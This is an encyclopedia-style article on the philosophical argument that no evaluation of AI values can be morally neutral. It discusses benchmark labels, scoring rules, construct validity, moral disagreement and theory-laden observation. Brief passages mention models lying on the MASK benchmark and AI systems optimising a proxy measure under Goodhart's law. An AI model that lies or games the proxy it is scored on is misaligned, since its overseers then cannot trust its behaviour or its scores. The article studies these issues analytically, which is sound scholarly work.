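# The theory-ladenness argument against neutral evaluation of AI values

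## What an evaluation of AI values is, and the argument that none is neutral

The theory-ladenness argument against neutral evaluation of AI values concerns tests of whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system has good values. Such a test needs situations to put to the system, a record of which responses are right, and a way to turn the responses into a result. According to the argument, nobody can supply these without taking a side on moral questions that informed people dispute, and a developer who trains a system on the test builds that side into the system. The name comes from the philosophy of science, where an observation is theory-laden if selecting, describing or interpreting it depends on theoretical assumptions. The argument extends this idea from laboratory measurements to moral ones.

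Here, an AI system's "values" are the moral judgements that its answers and actions express, whether or not it has an inner life. Developers call their attempts to shape these values "alignment". *Measuring the Machine* (2026) distinguishes alignment from evaluation, which tests how well those attempts worked. According to Branford and Kraft's *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), the people who act on the results include engineers comparing versions of a model, firms choosing a model to deploy, regulators judging whether a model is ready for use, and journalists reporting on progress.

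### One test case and three choices

An evaluation is any procedure that gives an AI system test cases and turns its answers or behaviour into a result. The most common kind is the benchmark, a fixed set of test cases and a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. Each test case usually has a label, which is the answer that the designers record as correct or as the one humans gave. Machine learning researchers call the labels the ground truth and treat them as correct when checking a system. The scoring rule, which many papers call the metric, turns the system's answers into a number, grade or ranking.

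This vocabulary is usually uncontroversial when the test case is an arithmetic problem, but it is harder to apply to a moral one. Suppose a woman pastes her father's hospital record into a chat with an AI assistant. He died two nights ago, before she could reach him, and she has not brought herself to read the record. She asks the assistant to tell her that he did not suffer, but a nurse's entry records severe pain throughout his last night. The assistant can lie to comfort her, tell her the truth, however gently, or console her and avoid the question.

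Designers who use this item choose it over other tests of honesty, such as a lie told for money, which almost everyone condemns, or a lie that keeps a surprise party secret, which almost everyone allows. According to the UAB Reporter (2026), the philosopher Joshua May and his co-authors at Google DeepMind and elsewhere use the surprise party to show that only some details are morally relevant: the party bears on whether one may deceive one's spouse, but the day of the week does not. Anyone who writes variants of the hospital item must likewise decide whether it matters that the daughter asked for the lie, or that she will probably read the record one day. Each such detail has to be treated as either a relevant difference or noise. Designers must also decide how many items to include on truthfulness and how many on consolation.

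Two existing benchmarks show how much these decisions can differ. *TactfulToM* (2025) presents language models with white lies in social scenes, and a model does well by recognizing the kind motive behind the lie. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures when models lie and gives them an honesty score. The two are compatible, since a system can understand a white lie without telling one. But *TactfulToM* ends with the question of whether models should only interpret such lies or also produce them, and labeling the hospital item requires an answer.

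Designers can use moral theory to choose the label. Consequentialists judge an act by its outcomes. Deontologists judge it by whether it respects duties, such as a duty not to deceive, even where breaking the duty would do more good. Virtue ethicists ask what a person of good character would do. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) reports in its review of the field that benchmark designers have drawn on all three. A strict deontologist would mark the comforting lie wrong. A virtue ethicist would have to reconcile honesty with compassion. A consequentialist might mark the lie right because it brings relief, but consequentialists can disagree about which outcomes to count. Santa Clara University's *Truth and Consequences* quotes the philosopher Sissela Bok, who argued that people who weigh each white lie separately miss the cumulative harm of the practice.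 Her argument applies especially to an AI assistant that millions of people consult.

Labels can also come from a moral standard that nobody would call a theory. Here, a moral standard means any set of moral judgements specific enough to grade answers, such as a majority vote of paid annotators or a company document. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out the values that the AI company Anthropic intends for its Claude models. They acknowledge that many people accept white lies, such as pretending to like a gift, but they ask Claude to be substantially more honest than that. The blogger thezvi comments on this passage in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*: "Great choice, and yes you have to go all the way here." An annotator who thinks kindness excuses the lie would presumably mark Claude down on the hospital item for doing what its developer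 intended.

Designers must still choose a scoring rule, and that choice can change the ranking. Suppose they have settled that the truthful reply is correct, and they run ten such items on two assistants. The first tells the truth six times and lies four times. The second consoles and evades all ten times. If a truthful reply earns a point and anything else earns nothing, the first assistant scores 6 and the second scores 0. If evasion instead earns half a point and a lie loses a point, the first scores 2 and the second scores 5. The cases and labels are the same, but the ranking reverses because the second rule treats a lie as worse than evasion and the first does not.

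### What a score is evidence of

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is supposed to measure. It determines whether a high score on such items shows that an assistant is honest, let alone that it has good values. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea in 1955 for attributes that have no direct measure. Intelligence and virtue are such attributes, since no instrument measures them the way a ruler measures length.

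Branford and Kraft use a scheme by Wallach and colleagues (2025) that separates four stages between an idea and a score. The first is the background concept, which covers everything that different people mean by "good values". The second is the systematised concept, the one meaning that evaluators fix for the purpose at hand, for example "does not assert what it has reason to think false, even on request". The third is the measurement instrument, which includes the hospital item, and the fourth is the measurement, which is the score. Evaluators make much of the moral decision when they fix the meaning, before anyone has written a test case.

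Designers often skip that stage. Branford and Kraft report that, of the 445 language-model benchmarks reviewed by Bean and colleagues (2025), more than half used a contested definition of the concept or none at all, and slightly under half had no reported validation. Research on values is no better. Most of the 94 value-alignment papers covered in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* do not define values and use "preferences" as a stand-in. Moral theories may not be suitable constructs either. *Is ETHICS about ethics?* (2024), a critique of the well-known ETHICS benchmark, argues that philosophers built these theories to systematise moral considerations, not as constructs for measuring how anyone reasons in practice.

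Validity is a property of the inference drawn from a test more than of the test itself. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) therefore asks researchers to define the inference they want to draw, specify the conditions under which it would hold, gather evidence for and against those conditions, and limit the inference to what that evidence supports. A good score on the hospital item and its variants might support the claim that an assistant seldom tells comforting lies in typed English conversations. It gives weaker support to "this assistant is honest" and weaker still to "this assistant has good values". *The MASK Benchmark* provides an example of evidence that can help. It separately estimated how much each model values honesty by querying the model's preferences over many outcomes and comparing the honest outcomes with the dishonest ones. Models that valued honesty more tended to lie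 less often, though the correlation was moderate. This agreement is a reason to think that both procedures measure something like honesty, but it doesn't settle whether the daughter should be told the truth.

Construct validity and neutrality are separate matters, although critics of benchmarks often raise them together. May and his co-authors mention models that gave opposite answers to identical questions when the format changed from multiple choice to short free-form replies. This is a failure of validity, but it doesn't favor any moral view. Conversely, an evaluation could measure with perfect accuracy how closely a model follows a strict rule against lying, and still depend on a moral standard that many of its users reject.

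### Three senses of "neutral"

People who call an evaluation neutral may mean any of three things. It is neutral in its assumptions if it doesn't require choosing between moral standards that the people who will rely on its result disagree about. It is neutral in its effects if it doesn't give the followers of any standard an advantage, so that systems faithful to different standards score equally well. It is neutral in its reception if followers of every standard could accept its result.

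A benchmark can be neutral in its effects even though its labels assume disputed standards. Suppose a benchmark has a hundred items about comforting lies, and its designers label half by a standard that forbids all lies and half by a standard that permits kind ones. A system that never lies and a system that always lies kindly will both score 50, though every label assumes one of the two standards. Or suppose the two camps agree beforehand to settle the labels by a vote. The losers may accept the result, as losers accept an election, but the labels still assume the winners' view. A benchmark could also favor one side without assuming its standard. Suppose one could reward consistency across rewordings without assuming any disputed standard. Systems that follow a flat rule against lying would score higher, because that rule is easier to apply consistently than a standard that weighs circumstances.

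The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025) offers a definition close to neutrality of reception. An AI system's answer on a controversial topic is neutral if as many people as possible on each side would call it fair to their perspective, with the same percentage approving on each side. One could also ask both sides whether an evaluation is fair, but their approval would be a fact about the audience, while the sceptical argument is about what goes into the evaluation. From here on, "neutral" means neutral in its assumptions unless another sense is named.

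### The argument in steps

1. Whoever builds an evaluation of AI morality must choose its cases, its labels and its scoring rule.
2. Nobody can make these choices without moral judgements.
3. Any set of moral judgements detailed enough to grade a system is contested.
4. So no evaluation of AI morality is neutral.
5. Developers use evaluations to train and select systems, and optimisation amplifies whatever an evaluation rewards.
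6. So evaluations also spread the moral position that they embed.

This argument is a reconstruction, with premises from several literatures. Step 2 follows a model from philosophy of science, step 3 takes its disagreement from moral philosophy, and step 5 relies on Goodhart's law, an observation from economics and social science. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, by the philosopher LaCroix (2026), is perhaps the closest to a single statement of the whole argument. He calls benchmarks "not neutral instruments but normative artefacts" and describes how they entrench the assumptions inside them. But he argues from different premises. One is that every formal objective is only a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people care about. The other is that under uncertainty someone must decide which errors are tolerable, a problem that philosophers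 of science call inductive risk. He does not appeal to the theory-ladenness of observation.

Step 1 describes what designers do. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar's *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), a survey of 69 papers, sorts evaluations along similar lines, by their datasets, the behaviours they examine and their metrics. In an editorial for the AISB (2025) convention, Bertram Lomfeld and Daniel Hromada declare that "There is no neutral AI", arguing that anyone who collects data has already selected what to measure and what to leave out.

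Step 2 requires more than selection. The choices must be value-laden, meaning that they depend on a judgement about what is good, right or important. A thermometer is theory-laden, since its maker relied on a theory of how liquids expand, but no moral judgement follows from that. *Making Intelligence* (2022) argues that benchmarks are value-laden by comparing them with intelligence tests, which have long been disputed. It holds that ethical values enter through the choice and weighting of tasks, the standards of validity researchers select, and the feedback by which a benchmark shapes later work. Dung, in *Values in science and AI alignment research*, makes the broader claim that empirical research on alignment is strongly value-laden. The case seems more direct when the property being tested is itself moral. Snoswell and colleagues remark that one cannot define ethics or morality without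 committing to some ethical or metaethical theory, and they fall back on a commonsense notion of what one ought to do.

The important words in step 3 are "detailed enough". Nearly everyone agrees that an assistant should be honest and kind, but that agreement is too general to grade any of the three replies to the grieving daughter. LaCroix argues that as one counts more people, the set of specific preferences they all share shrinks towards nothing, and what remains (justice, fairness, welfare) is too coarse to serve as an objective for a machine. Informed people reasoning in good faith can hold different moral views, a condition that philosophers after John Rawls call reasonable pluralism. Benchmark builders have not converged either. *Position* (2026), a paper on evaluations of moral reasoning, finds that those who test the application of ethical theories each construct their own set of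 norms, so their results lack a common standard.

Step 4 follows from these premises and the definition of neutrality. An evaluation contains moral judgements detailed enough to grade a system, and people who will rely on the result dispute those judgements. The designers have therefore chosen between disputed standards, whether or not they noticed.

Step 5 concerns what developers do with an evaluation. Branford and Kraft describe how leaderboards bring prestige and customers, so laboratories build systems that will do well on them. An evaluation can also shape a model more directly, through training. Snoswell and colleagues point out that checking an answer is generally easier than producing a good one, so a developer can train a verifier to recognise good moral reasoning and then use it to train another model. That model learns to meet the verifier's standard. Goodhart's law is the observation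 that a measure tends to stop tracking its target once people optimise it, and *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) gives the reason: people, like AI agents, come to maximise the proxy instead of the value behind it. An assistant trained hard on the hospital item with the truthful label might learn to volunteer details of a painful death to relatives who never asked for them.

Step 6 is about scale. A few designers decide how to label the comforting lie, a developer trains on the label, and the designers' decision then affects every grieving user of the system. This can happen without the designers or the developer intending it. LaCroix adds that widespread use can make a benchmark's assumptions look natural or inevitable. *Culture in the Code* (2026) treats the result as a monoculture of values.

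Some critics draw a further, more disputed conclusion from this lack of neutrality, that evaluations cannot show whether an AI system's values are good. *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics* (LaCroix and Luccioni, 2025) concludes that a benchmark for the ethics of AI systems is impossible, and LaCroix holds that nobody can measure degrees of misalignment for sufficiently complex objectives, even in principle. The critics' conclusion does not follow from the lack of neutrality alone. It needs another premise, for instance that a result based on a disputed moral standard is no evidence of goodness to anyone who has not already accepted that standard. On that premise, someone who thinks the lie in the daughter's case was the decent reply could learn from an assistant's perfect truthfulness score how the assistant behaves, but not whether it behaves well.

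## Moral disagreement and the lack of an agreed answer key

Step 3 of the sceptical argument is that any set of moral judgements detailed enough to grade an AI system is contested. If so, the designers of a moral benchmark have no agreed answer key, meaning a full list of labels that everyone who relies on the result would accept. Two people who dispute the label on an arithmetic problem can redo the sum, but they have no comparable way to settle whether the assistant may tell the grieving daughter a comforting lie. Some explanations of moral disagreement help the sceptic more than others.

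### How philosophers divide

Disagreement among the general public might come from haste or ignorance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021), some theorists give special weight to disagreements among philosophers because they have training in moral reasoning, know one another's arguments and have spent years on the questions. Bourget and Chalmers's *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey* reports the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on 100 questions. Two concern Philippa Foot's trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the switch case, a bystander can divert it to a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, the bystander can save the five only by pushing a man off a bridge into the trolley's path.

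The table uses PhilPapers' *Survey Results* to show the percentage of respondents who accept or lean towards each answer. Respondents could endorse more than one answer, so some rows add up to more than 100 per cent.

| Question | Accept or lean towards | Other | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral theory | virtue ethics 37%, deontology 32%, consequentialism 31% | 34% | 1,741 |
| Switch case | switch 63%, don't switch 13% | 25% | 1,736 |
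| Footbridge case | don't push 56%, push 22% | 23% | 1,740 |
| Eating animals and animal products | eat both 48%, vegetarianism 26%, veganism 18% | 13% | 1,764 |
| Abortion, first trimester | permissible 82%, impermissible 13% | 6% | 1,122 |
| Capital punishment | impermissible 75%, permissible 18% | 7% | 1,122 |
| Moral realism | realism 62%, anti-realism 26% | 13% | 1,719 |

No moral theory comes close to a majority. Counting only respondents who endorsed exactly one theory, the shares fall to 25 per cent for virtue ethics, 21 for consequentialism and 20 for deontology. A designer who labels test cases by any one of these theories uses a standard that most of the philosophers surveyed don't lean towards.

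Moral theories also don't fully settle how people judge particular cases. Consequentialism seems to favour pushing the man, because five deaths are worse than one. But 31 per cent of respondents lean towards consequentialism and only 22 per cent would push, so some of the consequentialists don't give the answer usually attributed to their theory.

A designer might label each case with the majority answer instead of relying on a theory. If the correct answers on a two-item test were "switch" and "don't push", at most 56 per cent of the philosophers could get full marks, even though they have thought about these questions for much of their careers.

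### Three routes from disagreement

Moral disagreement can leave a benchmark without an agreed answer key in three ways. There may be no moral facts for the key to record. There may be moral facts but no agreed way to discover them. Or someone may know the facts but still owe people who reasonably disagree a justification before imposing the answer on them.

John Mackie gave the best-known argument from disagreement to the absence of moral facts. Moral codes vary between societies and periods, and he thought this variation reflects different ways of life. In his view, people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, not the other way round. He thought this explained the variation better than the hypothesis that most societies have badly distorted perceptions of objective values. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, people's ways of life could shape their moral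 opinions whether or not there are moral facts. The argument needs a further premise, such as David Wiggins's idea that people would agree on a truth under favourable circumstances. Realists can then answer that circumstances have rarely been favourable.

The argument from lack of knowledge grants that there may be moral facts. Sarah McGrath holds that your belief is not knowledge if another person denies it and you have no more reason to think that person mistaken than yourself. Suppose two annotators who reason equally well read the same case in the hospital item, but one marks the comforting lie right and the other marks it wrong. On McGrath's principle, neither knows the correct label, even if one of them happened to choose it. The principle is controversial, since some philosophers think that a person may keep a belief that an equal rejects. The sceptic about evaluation doesn't need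 it, however. Even if one annotator does know the correct label, a regulator who reads the score has no method that both sides would accept for telling which annotator that is.

Political philosophers who follow John Rawls ask for more than a true answer. They defend public reason, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* describes as a requirement that the rules of common life be justifiable to everyone they claim to bind. The requirement matters because, as Rawls saw it, reasonable people dissent too, not only foolish or selfish ones. In a passage quoted in *Reasonable pluralism and the domain of the political*, he calls a plurality of reasonable but incompatible doctrines the normal result of human reason under free institutions.

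Rawls explained this pluralism by the burdens of judgement, the factors that lead reasonable people to different conclusions. The evidence on moral questions is complex, for example, and people's different life experiences lead them to weigh the same considerations differently. *The Burdens of Judgment and Fallibilism* notes Charles Larmore's view that this explanation does not rely on scepticism. It doesn't rely on anti-realism either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains that Rawls declined to build realism into political justification because reasonable people dispute realism too. So someone who is certain, and even correct, that the comforting lie is wrong may still be unable to justify imposing that answer on people who reasonably reject it.

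It is unclear how far this requirement applies to AI evaluations. Rawls applied it to constitutional essentials and matters of basic justice, which don't include leaderboards. Larmore bases it on the respect due to people one coerces, and a benchmark score involves no coercion until someone with power acts on it. A firm that consults a benchmark when choosing a chatbot probably owes nobody a public justification. A regulator that bars a model from the market for failing the hospital item is much closer to what these philosophers had in mind. Gerald Gaus extends the requirement to the moral demands people make of one another in everyday life, so his version might also cover a developer who chooses the label that determines how an assistant answers millions of grieving users.

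The sceptic can therefore leave open whether moral facts exist. If users have no agreed way to identify the correct standard, designers have to choose between disputed standards and so give up neutrality. If the sceptic appeals to public reason instead, designers may be able to identify the correct standard but still have no justification for it that dissenters could accept.

Even if moral anti-realism is true, it would not be enough to establish the sceptic's conclusion. People can agree completely on matters where there is no independent truth, such as which side of the road to drive on, and an answer key that recorded only such agreement would be neutral. Anti-realism is also a contested premise, since 62 per cent of the philosophers surveyed lean towards realism.

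### The case that ethics benchmarks are impossible

LaCroix and Luccioni's argument against ethics benchmarks relies more on doubts about moral facts. Their April 2022 draft, *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, and the journal version, published in March 2025, reach the same conclusion but use metaethics differently. Metaethics is the branch of philosophy that asks what moral claims are and whether they can be true. In the draft, they say they will use metaethics to show why an ethics benchmark is impossible. In the journal version, they say only that they will use it to show how AI researchers take substantive claims about ethics for granted.

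Some researchers use moral dilemmas as test cases. Bjørgen and colleagues proposed them as benchmarks for the ethical performance of autonomous systems. Philosophers devise dilemmas for a different purpose. Foot used the trolley case to think about abortion, because few people have settled opinions about trolleys. Comparing the switch and footbridge cases shows that people care about more than the number of deaths, and a philosopher can then look for a theory that explains why. LaCroix (2022) objects in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* that this exercise does not reveal which act is correct in either case, and considers it a category mistake to use dilemmas as benchmarks.

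LaCroix and Luccioni go further and claim that dilemmas are designed to have no right answer, but their argument doesn't support this. Philosophers design dilemmas so that theories and intuitions conflict, and one side of a conflict can still be right. Only 6 per cent of respondents to the PhilPapers survey said that there is no fact of the matter in the switch case, while 8 per cent were undecided. Dilemmas are, however, designed to lack an agreed answer, which is already a serious problem for anyone who wants a neutral benchmark.

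One way around the lack of an agreed answer key is to ask the public. The Moral Machine is an online game in which visitors decide whom a self-driving car should spare when it cannot avoid killing someone. They choose, for example, between passengers and pedestrians, the young and the old, or people of higher and lower social status. *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), by Edmond Awad and colleagues, reports 40 million decisions in ten languages from 233 countries and territories. According to LaCroix's *A Category Mistake*, on the Blog of the American Philosophical Association, Awad and two of his co-authors later suggested that aggregating a set of about 500,000 responses could automate such decisions. A benchmark built on the same idea would mark a car's choice correct when it matched the average response.

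LaCroix and Luccioni object that the data are descriptive. According to MIT News, most respondents would spare law-abiding bystanders over jaywalking pedestrians, but it doesn't follow that a car ought to hit the jaywalker. It would follow if we added the premise that cars ought to do what most respondents prefer. That premise is itself a moral standard, and anyone who thinks a vote cannot settle who may be killed will reject it. The same question of whether people's judgments should set the standard arises wherever designers take labels from people, as with the crowd and expert labels in the ETHICS dataset.

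The data are also a weak guide to what people prefer. Designers want to know what is right in a given situation, but LaCroix writes in the Blog of the APA that they learn only what most survey respondents say they prefer. The sample is uneven, with at least 100 responses from each of 130 countries but fewer from each of about a hundred others. Awad and colleagues found three major clusters of countries with different preferences, and an average across the clusters may describe none of them.

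A defender could reply that the project was never meant to find moral truth. Awad and colleagues discuss how the preferences might contribute to "socially acceptable principles for machine ethics", and a benchmark based on those preferences could honestly be described as measuring social acceptability. But a car could then score well by reproducing the public's prejudices. If the average respondent preferred to spare people of higher social status, a car that did so would be scored as correct.

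LaCroix and Luccioni's central argument is that an ethics benchmark needs ground truth. An image-recognition benchmark can compare the answer "cat" with a fact about the picture. In their view, an ethics benchmark needs moral claims that are true whatever anyone thinks of them and that designers can discover. Researchers who build one therefore presuppose moral realism, often without noticing. Emotivists would object that "lying is wrong" expresses an attitude and is neither true nor false, and error theorists would object that all such claims are false. If either group is right, a benchmark could at most measure agreement with people's attitudes or conventions.

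If realism is controversial, nobody can assume that an ethics benchmark is possible, but this argument does not show that it is impossible. LaCroix and Luccioni themselves say that their point is not whether realism is true. Realism and mere attitudes are also not the only options. Constructivists hold, roughly, that moral claims can be true because of what people would agree to under suitable conditions, and a benchmark could try to record such truths. According to PhilPapers, 21 per cent of the 1,024 philosophers who answered a more detailed question about the nature of morality leaned towards constructivism.

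LaCroix and Luccioni consider the objection that a benchmark could perhaps sort right acts from wrong ones even if there are no moral facts. Unicorns don't exist, but engineers can train a vision system to tell pictures of unicorns from pictures of horses and zebras, and can check its answers. LaCroix and Luccioni reply that the unicorn labels correspond to real illustrations, and that people broadly agree on what counts as a unicorn. If there are no moral facts, researchers can collect accurate data about preferences or conventions, but not about morality. A benchmark labelled by convention would then measure a proxy while its designers claimed to measure ethics.

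The answer works against designers who claim to have found objective moral truth. But under this answer, labels for things that don't exist can still be accurate, provided that people agree on them. Designers could therefore write an uncontested answer key for cruelty, without settling whether moral facts exist, wherever people agree on what counts as cruelty about as well as they agree on what counts as a unicorn. People disagree about the hospital item, though, and they might disagree even if moral realism were true.

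LaCroix and Luccioni's last argument assumes that moral realism is true, for the sake of argument, and concerns rare situations. A system in the world can face an unlimited number of situations, and no dataset covers them all. Engineers can generate artificial examples or add rules for awkward cases, but they regard such fixes as brittle. They cite Google's photo-tagging feature, which labelled two African Americans as gorillas. Google responded by removing the category. An unfamiliar situation can at worst make a chess program lose the game, but it can lead a car or a medical robot to do serious harm.

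This is a good reason not to infer from a high score that a system will behave well everywhere. But it is a problem of construct validity, and it also applies to driving tests and medical exams, which sample a few situations out of many. We don't usually conclude that testing drivers is impossible. The problem also has little to do with neutrality, since it would remain if everyone accepted the same moral standard.

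### Whose values

LaCroix and Luccioni recommend that researchers stop asking how ethical a system is and instead ask how well it matches a stated set of values. They argue that "ethics" suggests an objective standard, while values always belong to somebody, so researchers who speak of values have to say which values they mean and whose. They describe alignment as a problem of delegation, in which a person (the principal) gives a task to an AI system (the agent). Problems can arise if their objectives differ or if one has information the other lacks. They add that even if utilitarianism were true, designers would have to ask whose utility counts. Many utilitarians would reply that everyone's does, although they disagree about who "everyone" includes.

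Suppose the designers of the hospital item follow this advice and replace the label "correct" with "what most of a panel of 200 hospice nurses would do". A reader who thinks the nurses are wrong can still accept the score as a measure of how often the assistant agrees with them. This is an improvement because readers don't have to treat the nurses' opinion as moral truth.

But the designers had to choose the nurses. They could have asked bereaved relatives, clergy or philosophers, and each panel might have produced a different key. If 120 nurses would tell the truth and 80 would lie, the label also leaves out the answer of 40% of the panel. Naming the panel makes the moral standard explicit, but the designers still have to choose between standards that the evaluation's users dispute.

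LaCroix and Luccioni say outright that researchers' work is never neutral, and they don't claim to restore neutrality. Their statement that values are "unambiguously relative" could mean that different people hold different values, which is obvious, or that no set of values is better than another, which is not obvious and which a realist would deny. Their proposal depends only on the first claim. A designer who relied on the second would be taking a metaethical position for granted, which is what LaCroix and Luccioni criticise in others.

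### How much the disagreement proves

Some apparent disagreements about values are really disagreements about facts. People may disagree about the death penalty because they disagree about whether it deters murder. In the hospital case, they may disagree about how long the lie would comfort the daughter, or how likely she is to read the record later. Research could narrow those differences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists other explanations that realists give for moral disagreement, including self-interest, prejudice and too little systematic reflection. Derek Parfit argued that secular moral reasoning is young, so it is too early to give up hope of agreement.

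John Doris and colleagues think that some moral disagreement would remain even if people were better informed. They draw on research by the psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett, who found that certain kinds of violence are more common among white Americans in the South than in the North. Cohen and Nisbett attribute this to a "culture of honor" that permits harsh responses to small insults. They trace it to settlers from herding societies, where a man known for violent revenge was less likely to have his cattle stolen. The difference between Southerners and Northerners does not seem to come from either group's ignorance of some fact. Doris and colleagues present this conclusion as tentative, and critics reply that more systematic reflection might still bring the two sides together.

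The trolley cases are better evidence on this point. The thought experiment stipulates the outcomes, so different predictions can't explain the disagreement, and the philosophers who disagree have thought about it at length. Designers also need an answer key now. Even if another century of inquiry would lead everyone to agree about the comforting lie, the people reading next month's scores would still disagree about it.

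Realists also point out that disagreement doesn't show that there is no truth. People have disagreed about the age of the Earth, and it has an age regardless. In *How is moral disagreement a problem for realism*, Enoch concludes that some arguments from disagreement can be dismissed and that others challenge realism without refuting it. Such arguments may also prove too much. Philosophers disagree about causation, free will and the existence of numbers, and Russ Shafer-Landau finds it implausible that there are no truths in any of these areas. Philosophers also disagree about anti-realism, so the same reasoning would apply to it.

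These replies damage any argument that rests on anti-realism, including part of LaCroix and Luccioni's. They are much less effective against a sceptic who says that the users of an evaluation have no agreed way to find the truth. Even if the hospital item has a correct label, that doesn't help people who have to share an answer key and cannot agree which label is correct.

Agreement on easy cases is a more serious problem for step 3. Almost all ethicists accept that pain is bad and that parents have a responsibility to look after their children. Slavery, once fiercely debated, now has few defenders. Even on some disputed questions, philosophers lean heavily one way, as the figures on abortion and capital punishment show. An answer key that followed these majorities would still take a side, since it would mark 13 per cent of philosophers wrong about abortion. But designers could use only cases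 on which practically nobody dissents, such as lying to a pensioner to get her savings. The resulting test would have uncontested labels, and it would still grade systems, because it would distinguish an assistant that helps fraudsters from one that refuses.

Step 3 is therefore false as it stands, because it covers *any* set of moral judgements detailed enough to grade a system. It is much more plausible if limited to judgements detailed enough to grade a general-purpose assistant across the situations it will meet in use. For a program that only books train tickets, the uncontested judgements may be nearly all that is needed to grade it. But an assistant that talks to millions of people will be asked about eating meat, abortion and end-of-life care for a parent, and an answer key that covers those questions has to go beyond what its users agree on.

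## Theory-laden observation in science and in ethics

Scientists who disagree about a theory can often check it against observations. If people who disagree about comforting lies could likewise set aside their principles and consider the hospital case itself, designers could collect labels from these moral observations without first choosing a moral theory. In step 2 of the argument, the sceptic denies that this is possible. The sceptic models this step on the thesis that even laboratory observations depend on theory. Most philosophers of science accept that thesis, but few think it prevents scientists from using observations to test theories.

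### From pointer readings to theory-laden seeing

In the first half of the twentieth century, logical empiricist philosophers wanted observation to be neutral. Carl Hempel thought that observation reports should describe facts anyone could check, such as a pointer coinciding with a mark on a dial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009, revised January 2026) explains that the empiricists also had a political reason for wanting neutrality. Some Nazis claimed that Jews and Aryans think so differently that German students should not have to learn Einstein's physics. The empiricists answered that the evidence for a theory does not depend on anyone's ethnicity.

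The French physicist Pierre Duhem had already noticed in 1906 that an observer who doesn't know the theory behind an experiment learns little by looking at it. He imagined a visitor to a laboratory who sees coils of wire, a small mirror on an iron bar and a moving spot of light. The physicist says that he is measuring the electrical resistance of a coil. The visitor sees the same things, but he would have to learn the theory of electricity to see them as a measurement. Duhem also argued that physicists never test a hypothesis by itself. They need further assumptions to derive a prediction, including assumptions about their instruments, so they can't tell from a failed prediction which assumption is false.

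Norwood Russell Hanson used Duhem's visitor in *Patterns of Discovery* (1958), the book that introduced the term "theory-laden". In his best-known example, Tycho Brahe, who believed that the sun circles the earth, and Johannes Kepler, who believed that the earth circles the sun, watch a sunrise together. Both have the same bright disc in view, but Tycho sees the earth's satellite starting its daily circuit, while Kepler sees the earth turning back towards its star. Rosenhagen (2019), in *Norwood Russell Hanson's Account of Experience*, explains that for Hanson, seeing something as the sun requires beliefs about what the sun is and how it behaves, and the two astronomers' beliefs differ. Hanson didn't regard this as a defect. He thought that without concepts, "microscopy would only be a kind of kaleidoscopy" and experience could not support or undermine any belief.

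In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists working in different paradigms, or frameworks of theory and practice, have no neutral language in which to compare their results. Paul Feyerabend held that an observation statement gets its meaning from the theory connected with it. Two sufficiently different theories would then share no observation statements, and no experiment could decide between them.

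### Four kinds of dependence

"Theory-laden" covers several kinds of dependence, some easier to correct than others. One is that theory guides what scientists notice. Kuhn imagined Galileo and a follower of Aristotle watching the same stone swing on a string. The Aristotelian thinks the stone's natural motion is towards the centre of the earth, so he records its weight, the height from which it started and the time it takes to come to rest. Galileo treats the swing as part of a circular motion, so he records the radius, the angle and the time per swing. Both records could be accurate, but each leaves out measurements the other man needs.

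Values can guide attention in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Kristen Intemann's example of research on whether low-risk births are safer at home or in hospital. Studies that favour hospitals typically count deaths, which are rare in both places, but leave out caesareans and episiotomies, which are relatively common in hospitals. The researchers had to decide what counts as a harm before they could compare the two places, and their decision helped determine which looked safer.

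Theory also affects what the words in a report mean. Some physicists once thought that heat was a fluid called caloric, while later ones explained it by the motion of particles. Both could record the same temperature reading but understand "temperature" differently. Reports also vary in how much theory they contain. A doctor who examines a feverish patient might report red spots, symptoms of measles, or measles, and each report commits her to more than the one before.

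A bolder claim is that theory changes what people perceive. In 1949 the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman gave subjects brief glimpses of playing cards, some in the wrong colour, such as a black four of hearts. The subjects reported the odd cards as normal and described them correctly only after repeated exposures. Similarly, the physicist Arthur Worthington drew splashes from memory as symmetrical, and was shocked when photographs in 1894 showed that they were irregular. He then found that he had drawn some irregular splashes years before and dismissed them as accidents.

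Finally, theory determines what an instrument's reading indicates. A mercury thermometer shows the height of a column. A nurse who reads it as her patient's temperature assumes, perhaps without ever having thought about it, that mercury expands regularly as it warms. If that were false, the reading would be no guide to the patient's temperature. Brain scanners depend on many more assumptions. Researchers who use functional magnetic resonance imaging need theories about magnetism, blood oxygen and nerve cells to turn radio signals from protons into a coloured picture of brain activity.

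### Do beliefs change what people see?

The philosopher Jerry Fodor disputed the claim that beliefs shape perception. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because one has arrowheads pointing outwards at its ends and the other has arrowheads pointing inwards. The lines still look unequal to someone who has measured them, although knowing their lengths should dispel the illusion if beliefs shaped perception. Fodor inferred that perception is largely modular, meaning that it works without access to most of what the perceiver believes. If so, Tycho and Kepler could have the same visual experience at dawn, and scientists with rival theories could test those theories against what they both see.

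Siegel and Silins's *Theory Dependence and Observation* distinguishes a perceptual experience, which is how things look, from a perceptual belief, which is what the person takes to be there. Bruner and Postman's subjects may have formed a wrong belief about a card that looked just as it was. To show that expectations affect perceptual experience, one has to rule this out. The paper also describes a case in which careful training failed to produce the expected observation. Before Venus passed across the sun in 1874, astronomers practised on models to see the "black drop effect", a distortion of the planet's outline, but most didn't see it during the event.

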